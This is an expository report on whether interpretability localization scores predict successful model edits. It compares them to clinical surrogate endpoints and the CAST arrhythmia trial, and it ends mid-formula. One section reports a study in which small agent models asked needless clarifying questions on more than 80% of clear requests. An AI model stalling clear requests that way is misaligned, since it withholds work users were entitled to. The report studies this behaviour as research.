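# Do Interpretability Localization Scores Predict Whether Model Edits Work?

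## Localizing a behaviour in a neural network and editing it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work tries to locate a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right country, and several methods score how much each part of the network contributes to it. Model editing changes one behaviour of a trained model by altering some of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, without retraining the whole model. Some people use localization scores to choose which weights to edit. Direct evidence on whether the scores help with that choice is recent. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, knew of no earlier work that had made this its main question.

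### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Given the prompt "Paris is located in", a good model puts most of the probability on "France".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors, one per position in the text, then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the position of "in" can weight the vectors at "Paris", "is" and "located" and bring some of their content forward (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based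 Language Models*, 2024). The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons (14,336 per block in Llama-3.1-8B), passes them through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original size.

Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some normalization steps, a typical layer does this at position $i$:

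$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_k \mathrm{head}_k(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i'' = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i')$$

The running total $h_i$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Whatever a block in layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still part of the sum that layer 20 receives, so a component can affect any later component, not just the next one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. A later component can also outweigh what an earlier one added.

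In this report, a site is any part of the network that someone might score or edit: a layer, a weight matrix, an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. Activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular input, so they change with the prompt while the weights stay the same.

### From finding a fact to changing it

Most of the research uses simple facts as its test case, because the right answer is short and easy to check. Hase and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). The prompt contains $s$ and $r$, and $p(o \mid s, r)$ is the probability that the model completes it with $o$. The prompt can be varied by paraphrasing $r$, for example as "is situated in", or by replacing $s$ with a neighbour, which is a different subject with the same correct answer, such as Marseille.

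Localizing the fact means finding the sites that contribute to the answer "France". Researchers compute a localization score for each site in the unedited model. In causal tracing, the best-known method, they damage the input, restore one internal state, and measure how much this recovers the right answer.

Editing the fact means changing the weights so that the model gives another answer, such as "Italy". *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) defines the goal by two conditions on the edited model $M'$. It should return the new answer for the chosen query $Q$, and for every other query $Q'$ it should return what the old model returned, $M'(Q') = M(Q')$. Taken literally, the second condition is too strict, because it would keep the old answer for rewordings such as "Paris is situated in". People want an edit to carry over to rewordings of the same fact but leave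 answers about Marseille unchanged. Editing also differs from steering, which alters activations while the model runs but doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the intervention does.

The usual way to combine the two tasks is called locate-then-edit, which means finding where the model stores a fact and then changing the weights there. Datta and colleagues say that most existing editing methods work this way. The developers of the two best-known ones, ROME and MEMIT, used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues call the assumption behind this practice "reasonable", and it seems so, since knowing which weights hold "France" ought to help in replacing it with "Italy". Earlier research had also suggested that MLP blocks store key-value pairs, in which the vector for "Paris" matches a key and the block adds a value that favours "France". If so, an edit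 replaces one value with another, and finding the right block is a large part of the task.

Researchers still commonly use localization scores to predict whether edits will work. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, ran causal tracing on 100 prompts per model and edited the six consecutive layers with the highest total score: layers 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 9 to 14 in OLMo-2-7B, and 12 to 17 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 had the most concentrated scores, which they took to suggest highly localized storage, "favorable for precise editing". The claim about editing is a prediction based on a measurement of the unedited model, and it still needs evidence.

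### What a score is supposed to save

The obvious alternative to localization is to try an edit at every site and keep the best. For 1,000 facts in a 32-layer model, that takes 32,000 edits if each edit changes a single layer. Layers are also the coarsest choice of site. In models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, Li and Subramani count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Testing an edit at each of these, let alone at combinations of them, is impractical.

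Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method that keeps its updates away from directions in activation space that existing knowledge depends on. When they estimated those directions from Wikipedia text, as is usual, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 88.2% to 10.9%. When they used text that the model itself had generated, the score after the same number of edits was 79.9%. Related prompts, such as one checking that Marseille is still in France, would not have revealed this difference. To evaluate possible edit sites properly, researchers would therefore need to run a set of broader tests as well as a few related prompts for every site.

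Researchers can compute a localization score without making any edits, and they can compute it on a small sample and reuse the answer, as Kwon and colleagues did with their 100 prompts. How much time this saves depends on the score. On GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues found that their own score, which uses gradients (the sensitivity of the model's error to each weight), picked a layer about 30 to more than 60 times faster than trying every layer. Causal tracing was much slower, and in some cases took about as long as the exhaustive search. Trial and error can also be limited to a sample. When Datta and colleagues used a tenth of a dataset to search for the best layer, the layer they found performed close to the best one on the remaining nine tenths. A score should therefore be compared with a small search like this, as well as with the infeasible search over every site and every fact.

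Researchers hope that model editing will do more than correct facts about cities. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability. They assess a finding by how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps. "Surgical interventions" are among their main examples. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, whereas repairing the responsible components could leave the rest of the model unchanged. They concede that this is not yet fully practical. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, makes a similar case for a research team at Google DeepMind, calling for work that researchers can check on tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

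Orgad and colleagues place model editing that draws on the key-value picture among the work that is already both concrete and well tested. That seems right for the editing methods but is less clear for the localization used to choose the site, because an edit that works in layer 6 might have worked as well in layer 12. By their definition, a decision counts as an action if people would not have made it without the finding. A localization score would meet this stricter test if it led people to sites they would otherwise have passed over and if edits there worked better.

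One objection to judging research by its practical use, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to David Bau, is that nobody can tell in advance which techniques will turn out to be useful, so curiosity is a good enough reason to pursue them. This is a good defence of studying where models store facts, but it doesn't support using a localization score to decide where to edit.

### Three meanings of "localized"

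Part of the difficulty is that "localized" is ambiguous. "The fact is localized in layer 6" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The claim can be *representational*: it is possible to read the fact there. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If a probe can tell the right country from the vector at "Paris" after layer 6, and can do the same for cities outside its training data, the information is present in a usable form.
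- It can be *causal*: intervening there while the model runs changes the answer. Someone sets the output of the layer's MLP block to zero, for instance, and the probability of "France" drops.
- It can be *editable*: changing the weights there changes the fact within bounds. The model now says "Italy", also when the question has a different wording, and Marseille stays where it was.

All three need a comparison with other locations before they give much evidence that a behaviour is localized in one place. A probe or an edit may work equally well on the next layer up.

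None of the claims follows from another by definition, as the Paris example shows. A probe may find information about France at a point in the residual stream where no later component uses it, so intervening on that information does nothing. An early block may only join the pieces of a long city name into one unit, so knocking it out destroys the answer even though no information about the country can be read there yet. A site can also be editable without holding readable information or affecting the original answer. Because every block adds to the same stream, one could take a block in layer 12 that contributes nothing to "France" and change its weights so that it adds a large push towards "Italy" whenever the subject is Paris. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A site through which the answer passes for every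 city in Europe may have a large causal effect and still be a poor place for an edit, if changing its weights for Paris also changes the answer for Marseille.

These cases are hypothetical, but Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found something similar in working models. They gave a small agent a one-line request and a list of three items, and it had to either act or ask a clarifying question. They studied five model families, after excluding others that always asked, never asked or could not follow the reply format. Four of the five asked a needless question on more than 80% of the clear requests.

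In those four families, a probe could detect from the activations that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask a needless question. The researchers then set that representation firmly to "clear" in two of the families. This removed at most one needless question out of 74 in Qwen2.5-3B and none out of 76 in gemma-2-2b.

A different direction in the activations, one that tracked the coming decision to ask or act, did have a causal effect. A strong push along it turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model family. A milder push changed 12% to 20% of cases in four families and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4. The researchers tried random directions only at the milder setting, where they changed almost nothing, so the strong-push results lack a control of equal strength. Even so, the causal evidence is consistent across all five families.

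Zavattari and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights in the layers around the causal site. They decided beforehand that a successful edit had to reduce needless questions, lose few legitimate ones, and do no real damage to other abilities. The edit met these criteria reliably in one model family, Qwen, and failed in three others. In Phi-4, the result depended on the random seed. The failures show that this editing method did not work at the site, though other methods might. Still, the strong causal result was a poor predictor of whether the edit would work.

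The three properties are defined separately, but they may still be related in practice. Localization scores could help predict whether an edit will succeed, much as a person's height helps predict their weight, even if reading a fact at a site, or disrupting it there, never guarantees success. The question is how well a site's high scores on the first two kinds of evidence predict whether changing its weights will work.

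## When one measurement may stand in for another

Since the 1980s, statisticians who design clinical trials have studied when one measurement can stand in for another. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in HER2-positive early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die, but only about 6 for a fifth to die or relapse. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time. Relapse-free survival then serves as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers take after treatment and use in place of the outcome they care about.

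A surrogate should correlate strongly with the outcome, but that is far from sufficient. Most of the statistical work since then has been on what else a surrogate needs.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the candidate surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of the hypothesis that $Z$ has no effect on $S$ is also a valid test of the hypothesis that $Z$ has no effect on $T$. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write this as

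$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

where $f(S)$ is the probability distribution of $S$ and $f(S \mid Z)$ is its distribution given the treatment. In words, the treatment leaves $S$ unchanged exactly when it leaves $T$ unchanged.

Since the definition involves $Z$, a measure can be a surrogate only with respect to particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may stand in for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not of drugs that lower cholesterol.

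Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so Prentice derived conditions that researchers can examine within one. The central condition is

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

Once we know a patient's $S$, knowing their treatment $Z$ gives us no further information about the outcome $T$. A second condition, $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$, requires $S$ to carry some information about $T$. Buyse and Molenberghs list two more criteria, that $Z$ affects $S$ and that $Z$ affects $T$.

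To see what the central condition achieves, average over the possible values of $S$:

$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS = \int f(T \mid S)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

On the right, the treatment appears only in $f(S \mid Z)$. A treatment that doesn't change $S$ therefore can't change $T$ either.

People usually want to reason the other way, from an effect on $S$ to an effect on $T$, and for that the four criteria are enough only when $S$ has just two possible values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a counterexample with three:

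| Level of $S$ | Chance of the bad outcome, in either group | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The treatment shifts $S$, $S$ predicts the outcome, and the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome once $S$ is known. Yet 56% of patients in each group have the bad outcome, because the treatment moves some people to the safest level of $S$ and others to the most dangerous one. Prentice ruled out such cases by also assuming that changes in $S$ do not cancel out. He expected this assumption to be harmless usually but thought researchers should justify it.

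In practice the central condition is the hard one. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial of interferon-α for age-related macular degeneration, which gradually takes away patients' sight, to ask whether losing two lines on an eye chart within 6 months can stand in for losing three lines within a year. Interferon was harmful. The early loss affected 54% of patients on interferon and 37% of those on placebo, and the later loss affected almost the same proportions, 54% and 38%. The odds of the later loss were about 19 times as high for patients who had the early loss as for those who didn't.

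So far $S$ looks excellent, but among patients without the early loss, 9 of 40 on interferon (23%) and 9 of 65 on placebo (14%) still had the later loss. With so few patients, this gap could easily be chance. We would also see it if interferon did some of its damage in a way that the 6-month test misses. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) point out in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that a statistical test of this kind can rule out a bad surrogate but can never confirm a good one, because that would require proving that a difference is exactly zero.

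### Why correlation is not enough

Doctors often give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery. In some patients the surgeon then finds no invasive cancer left, which is called a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients treated this way. A complete response predicted a much better outcome for the individual patient, with relapses and other serious events occurring at less than half the rate seen in the other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44).

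The same analysis compared the trials with each other. A drug's effect on complete responses did not reliably predict its effect on relapses and deaths. Differences in the effect on complete responses explained 3% of the variation in the effect on relapses and deaths, with a confidence interval from 0 to 25%. If complete response were a good surrogate, the drugs that produced many more complete responses should also have prevented many more relapses and deaths.

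Buyse and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. Patients with less aggressive tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they get, and this alone produces a correlation. A drug can also affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, for example by being toxic. And if doctors treat patients without a complete response more aggressively after surgery, those patients may catch up, which would erase the better drug's survival advantage.

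Trials have also paid for this mistake in lives, most famously with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised mortality.

### What came after Prentice

The central condition demands that $S$ account for all of the treatment's effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed to estimate how much of the effect it accounts for. If $\beta$ is the effect of $Z$ on $T$, and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for $S$, the proportion explained is

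$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

In a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men, about 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 8.8% on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year cut the drug's estimated effect from −0.261 to −0.131 (in log-odds), so cholesterol seemed to explain half of it. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

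$PE$ can reach 591% because it is not really a proportion, and it goes above 1 whenever the adjustment reverses the sign of the effect. It is also very imprecise unless the treatment effect is large relative to its standard error. Freedman and colleagues considered a surrogate that truly explains the entire treatment effect. If that effect is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for significance, researchers have at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains even half of it. At four standard errors the chance rises to 92%, but few trials find such clear effects.

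A deeper problem, which also affects Prentice's central condition, is that both methods compare patients who reached the same $S$ under different treatments, and these patients may not be alike. A man whose cholesterol is 250 after a year on cholestyramine probably started out higher than a man who has 250 on placebo, and his higher cholesterol in earlier years may already have harmed his arteries.

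Frangakis and Rubin's answer, from 2002, was principal stratification, which Weir and Taylor (2022) review in *Informed decision‐making*. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, $S(0)$ under one treatment and $S(1)$ under the other, and likewise two potential outcomes, $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. Sort the patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$. The treatment can't change which group someone belongs to, so comparisons within a group are fair. $S$ is a principal surrogate if, for every value $s$,

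$$f\big(T(1) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big) = f\big(T(0) \mid S(0) = S(1) = s\big)$$

Under the requirement that Frangakis and Rubin call causal necessity, the treatment can affect the outcome $T$ only if it affects the surrogate $S$. The treatment therefore has no effect on $T$ among patients whose $S$ it leaves unchanged. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a later paper on the method, adds that for a surrogate to be useful, the treatment should also have some effect on $T$ among the patients whose $S$ does change.

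The weakness is that nobody can observe both $S(0)$ and $S(1)$ for the same patient, so researchers don't know which group each patient belongs to and need further assumptions to estimate anything.

### Association between patients and between trials

The most widely used approach today goes back to Buyse and Molenberghs, who objected that $PE$ runs two different things together. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, make this explicit for normally distributed measures:

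$$PE = \lambda\, \rho_Z\, \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of the treatment on $S$, $\rho_Z$ is the correlation between $S$ and $T$ after adjusting for treatment, and $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of $T$ divided by that of $S$. The correlation describes how $S$ and $T$ vary together across patients, while $\alpha/\beta$ compares the treatment's effects on the two. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting the correlation separately from the inverse ratio, which is the relative effect, $RE = \beta/\alpha$. In the eye trial, $RE$ is about 0.94 on the log-odds scale. But one trial gives only one such ratio, and using it to predict the next trial assumes that the ratio stays the same.

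With several trials, researchers can check. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, the model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

and, in its simpler version, there are two measures of surrogacy:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \mathrm{corr}(\varepsilon_{S}, \varepsilon_{T})^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \mathrm{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2$$

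The individual-level measure shows whether patients with a better $S$ than others in their treatment group also have a better $T$. The trial-level measure shows whether treatments with a larger effect on $S$ also have a larger effect on $T$, which is what someone choosing a treatment needs to know. Complete response in breast cancer had a strong individual-level association but not a strong trial-level one. Relapse-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer had a strong association at both levels, with a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85 across eight trials.

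A good trial-level result may not last. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progresses predicted survival with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of what can happen when doctors have more effective treatments to offer after the cancer has progressed.

The method also needs many trials, and the result can depend on what researchers treat as a trial. Molenberghs and colleagues had only five trials of a schizophrenia drug, so they also ran the analysis with each of the 176 participating doctors as a separate unit. The trial-level $R^2$ was consistently higher with the five trials, but a regression on five points can easily overstate the fit.

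It is also unclear how high $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ has to be. Any value below 1 leaves some uncertainty about the next treatment's effect on $T$, however many patients researchers recruit. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) describes a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on $S$ that predicts a nonzero effect on $T$. If no plausible drug could produce an effect that large, the surrogate is of little use, even if the correlation is fairly high.

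A single trial that finds an effect on a surrogate but not on the final outcome is weak evidence that the surrogate is invalid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials that had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on a valid surrogate and a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths. Many such trials would find the first effect and miss the second, although both were real.

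### What trial reports now have to say

Two 2024 checklists by Manyara, Davies and colleagues cover trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plan researchers write before the trial, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the finished report.

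Researchers should state that the outcome is a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, and explain why they could not use that one. They should give the evidence that the surrogate is valid, or say that there is none, and state whether the evidence applies to this treatment, disease and population. The protocol should also list the other surrogates they considered, because otherwise they could pick whichever one suits them. Both checklists also cover whether the trial is large and long enough to reveal harms, and any plans to verify the result on the real outcome.

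The checklists require both individual-level and trial-level association for validation, but do not prescribe a statistical method. One example is a trial that used parathyroid hormone as its surrogate, citing observational studies in which patients with high levels died more often. Manyara and colleagues judge this evidence insufficient. They contrast it with the evidence for blood pressure, where larger reductions were associated with fewer strokes and deaths across 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. Even so, they would want further evidence before using blood pressure to judge renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidneys.

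### From patients to facts

Much of this carries over to model editing. The unit is a fact or other behaviour instead of a patient, the treatment is an edit at a given site, and the outcome is a reliable change in behaviour when people use the model. Editing many facts at layer 6 is like one trial, and editing the same facts at layer 12 is like another.

With some computing time, researchers who edit models can copy the weights, edit a fact at layer 6 in one copy and at layer 12 in the other, and observe both potential outcomes. Doctors can observe only one outcome per patient, and this missing information makes principal stratification very difficult in medicine.

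Researchers who edit models are worse off than medical researchers in another respect. One patient's pill does not normally affect another patient, but facts in a model share a network, so an edit to a fact about Paris can change the model's answer about Marseille. When researchers make thousands of edits to the same model, as Kwon and colleagues did, part of the outcome is due to the whole set of edits and not to any one fact.

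The localization score itself poses a more serious problem for the comparison. A surrogate has to respond to the treatment, but researchers compute the localization score before they edit the model. Suppose we use the score as $S$ and let $Z$ indicate whether the model is edited. Editing can't change a score that has already been computed, so $f(S \mid Z) = f(S)$ always holds. If the score were a valid surrogate by Prentice's definition, no edit could affect the outcome.

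Medicine has a better counterpart in the markers that doctors measure to decide which treatment to give. They test a breast tumour for the HER2 protein before prescribing a drug that targets it. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a review of cancer imaging, distinguishes two kinds of marker. A prognostic marker is associated with a better or worse outcome whatever the treatment. A predictive marker identifies patients who benefit more from one treatment than from another. To show that a marker is predictive, researchers need evidence, preferably from a randomized trial, that the benefit of the treatment varies with the marker. *A research framework for evaluating upstream multimodal sarcopenia risk domains*, a paper on muscle loss in old age, stresses that an association with the outcome is not enough.

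A localization score could easily be prognostic without being predictive. Perhaps the facts that a model knows best have high scores and are also hard to overwrite, at any layer. The scores would then correlate with editing success, negatively in this case, and still be no help in choosing a layer. A simple model separates the possibilities. Let $L_{i\ell}$ be the localization score of fact $i$ at site $\ell$, and let $Y_{i\ell}$ be the success of an edit there:

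$$Y_{i\ell} = a_i + b_\ell + c\,L_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_{i\ell}$$

The term $a_i$ is how easy fact $i$ is to edit at any site, and $b_\ell$ is how good site $\ell$ is for editing facts in general. If $c$ is positive, a fact's own scores help to choose the site for that fact, which is fact-level prediction. Even if $c$ is zero, the scores might help to choose sites for all facts at once, because sites with high average scores might also have a high $b_\ell$. Kwon and colleagues relied on this layer-level prediction when they edited the same six layers for every fact. Evidence for one kind of prediction is not evidence for the other. Layer-level evidence is also hard to collect, since a model with 32 layers gives only 32 data points, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other.

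### Two links

If the localization score is the marker, the edited model's test score is the surrogate. Researchers can't observe everything the edited model will do in use, so they give it a limited set of prompts and count how often it gives the new answer where it should and the old answer elsewhere. A claim that localization helps editing therefore depends on whether the localization score predicts the test score and whether the test score predicts behaviour in use.

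Prentice's central condition applies almost word for word to the second link. Let $Z$ be the site of the edit, $S$ the test score and $T$ the behaviour in use. The condition is then $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$, which means that among edits with the same test score, behaviour in use does not depend on the site. Suppose edits at layers 6 and 12 both pass 95% of the test prompts, but edits at layer 12 tend to fail in longer conversations. The test score would then be a poor surrogate for comparing these two layers, though it might still be good enough for comparing two editing methods at layer 6.

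Two fairly strong correlations can combine into a weak one. Suppose the localization score correlates with the test score at 0.7, and the test score correlates with behaviour in use at 0.7. If the relations are linear and the localization score has no other connection with behaviour in use, the correlations multiply to 0.49, so the localization score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in behaviour in use. If it may have other connections, the correlation between the localization score and behaviour in use could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. In medicine, 0.7 would not count as strong. A review of cancer trials, cited by Manyara and colleagues, classed as low any correlation of 0.7 or below between effects on the surrogate and effects on survival, and 52% of the surrogates fell in that range.

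Someone who wants to choose edit sites by a localization score should therefore be able to answer these questions:

1. For the same fact and the same editing method, do edits at high-scoring sites work better than edits at low-scoring sites, and better than edits at random ones?
2. Does the score improve on a small trial-and-error search over a sample of facts?
3. How large must the difference in score between two sites be before it predicts a difference in the outcome?
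4. Does the relation hold for models, editing methods and kinds of behaviour other than those in which researchers first found it?
5. Did the researchers settle on this score before they saw the results of the edits, and which others did they try?
6. Among edits with equal test scores, does the site still affect what the model does in use?
7. Do high-scoring sites keep their advantage when researchers measure behaviour in use directly, including any damage to unrelated abilities?

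## How a proxy stops tracking its outcome

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart problems. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) points out that nobody had yet tested whether suppressing the beats kept patients alive.

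The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomized to a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the proxy, because the drugs had already reduced extra beats in every randomized patient.

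The final results for encainide and flecainide, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), cover 1,498 patients over an average of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, and later stopped the moricizine part because of excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so watching for them would not have warned doctors.

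In 1991 the investigators could not explain the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and excite the same tissue again, which can start a dangerous arrhythmia. On this account, the drug suppressed the beats doctors were counting and made a deadlier kind of arrhythmia more likely.

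### The causal diagrams behind such failures

Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams of how a surrogate $S$ can correlate with an outcome $T$ and still mislead people about a treatment:

- $S$ is a by-product of the disease and plays no part in causing $T$.
- The disease leads to $T$ along several paths, and the treatment blocks only the path through $S$.
- The treatment works along a path that does not include $S$, or $S$ is too insensitive to register its effect.
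- The treatment also affects $T$ through mechanisms that have nothing to do with the disease.

They considered unintended mechanisms the most important problem. They also admitted they could only speculate about which diagram fits which failed surrogate, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands the causal pathways.

Since editing can't change a localization score, we define the treatment $Z$ as moving the edit to a site with a higher score. Let $S$ be the score of the edited site and $T$ the success of the edit. Moving the edit raises $S$, and we want to know how it affects $T$.

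If a disease has several paths and the treatment blocks only one, an improvement in the proxy $S$ overstates the benefit. An edit at the highest-scoring layer would fail in the same way if the model could still retrieve "France" through layers the edit didn't change. One test is to knock out those layers after the edit and check whether the model outputs the old answer less often.

The opposite problem occurs when a treatment affects the outcome without acting through $S$, so it works but looks useless when judged by $S$. In model editing, this would mean that edits at low-scoring layers succeed as often as edits at high-scoring ones. Testing for this requires some edits at low-scoring layers, which researchers will skip if they trust the score.

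### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, as in CAST, the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox, which they defined as a case where the treatment has a positive effect on $S$ and $S$ has a positive effect on $T$, but the treatment has a negative effect on $T$. They showed that it can happen even when $S$ meets several of the formal definitions of a good surrogate, including that of a principal surrogate.

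Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use a looser definition that only requires $S$ and $T$ to be positively associated. They list three sources of the paradox, drawing on VanderWeele (2013).

One source is a direct effect that bypasses $S$ and runs the other way. In a linear model, if the treatment raises $S$ by $\alpha$, each unit of $S$ raises $T$ by $\gamma$, and the direct effect is $\delta$, then

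$$\text{total effect on } T = \alpha\gamma + \delta$$

The total is negative whenever the direct harm is larger than $\alpha\gamma$. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments in which the benefit and harm nearly cancelled. Cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Counting only heart deaths would have hidden this harm, so researchers need to measure the whole outcome and check, as Prentice's central condition requires, whether the treatment still affects it among patients with the same $S$. A high-scoring layer could have the same fault if editing it were a good way to change the fact about Paris but also damaged other abilities more than editing any other layer would.

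The paradox can also come from common causes of $S$ and $T$. Let $U$ be a patient's general health, and suppose that

$$S = U + \alpha Z, \qquad T = 2U - S$$

Without treatment, $S$ and $T$ both equal $U$, so they correlate perfectly. Treatment raises $S$ by $\alpha$ and lowers $T$ by $\alpha$, because $S$ is harmful, which good health had concealed. If $S$ were a harmless by-product, treatment would not change $T$. Researchers can test for a common cause by comparing patients who have the same $U$, if they can measure it, or by changing $S$ in a randomized experiment. Among layers, weight size could be a common cause if layers with large weights tended both to score high and to be edited successfully. The score would then not predict edit success among layers with weights of similar size.

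The remaining source is harder to see, because nothing harmful needs to happen along the way. The treatment may improve $S$ in some individuals and change $T$ in others. Take ten patients, with 1 as the good value of both measures:

| | $S$ untreated | $S$ treated | $T$ untreated | $T$ treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six patients whose $T$ is always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four patients whose $T$ equals $S$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
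| Mean of all ten | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Without treatment, $S$ and $T$ match in every patient. Treatment raises the mean of $S$ by 0.2 but lowers the mean of $T$ by 0.4, even though it affects $T$ only through $S$ and a higher $S$ never lowers any patient's $T$. This happens because treatment raises $S$ in six patients without changing their $T$, and lowers both $S$ and $T$ in four others.

Researchers who choose one layer for all facts by its average score could run into a similar problem. They might switch to a layer that scores higher for six facts that resist editing at every layer, but lower for four facts that were easy to edit at the old layer. They can detect this by comparing the two layers fact by fact, but not from the averages alone.

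How likely is the paradox in a new trial? Elliott and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from earlier trials, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extended to take account of patients' characteristics. Suppose that the treatment effects $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ vary from trial to trial according to a joint normal distribution, with means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$, standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$, and correlation $\rho$. If we know the new trial's effect on $S$ to be $s$, the probability of harm is

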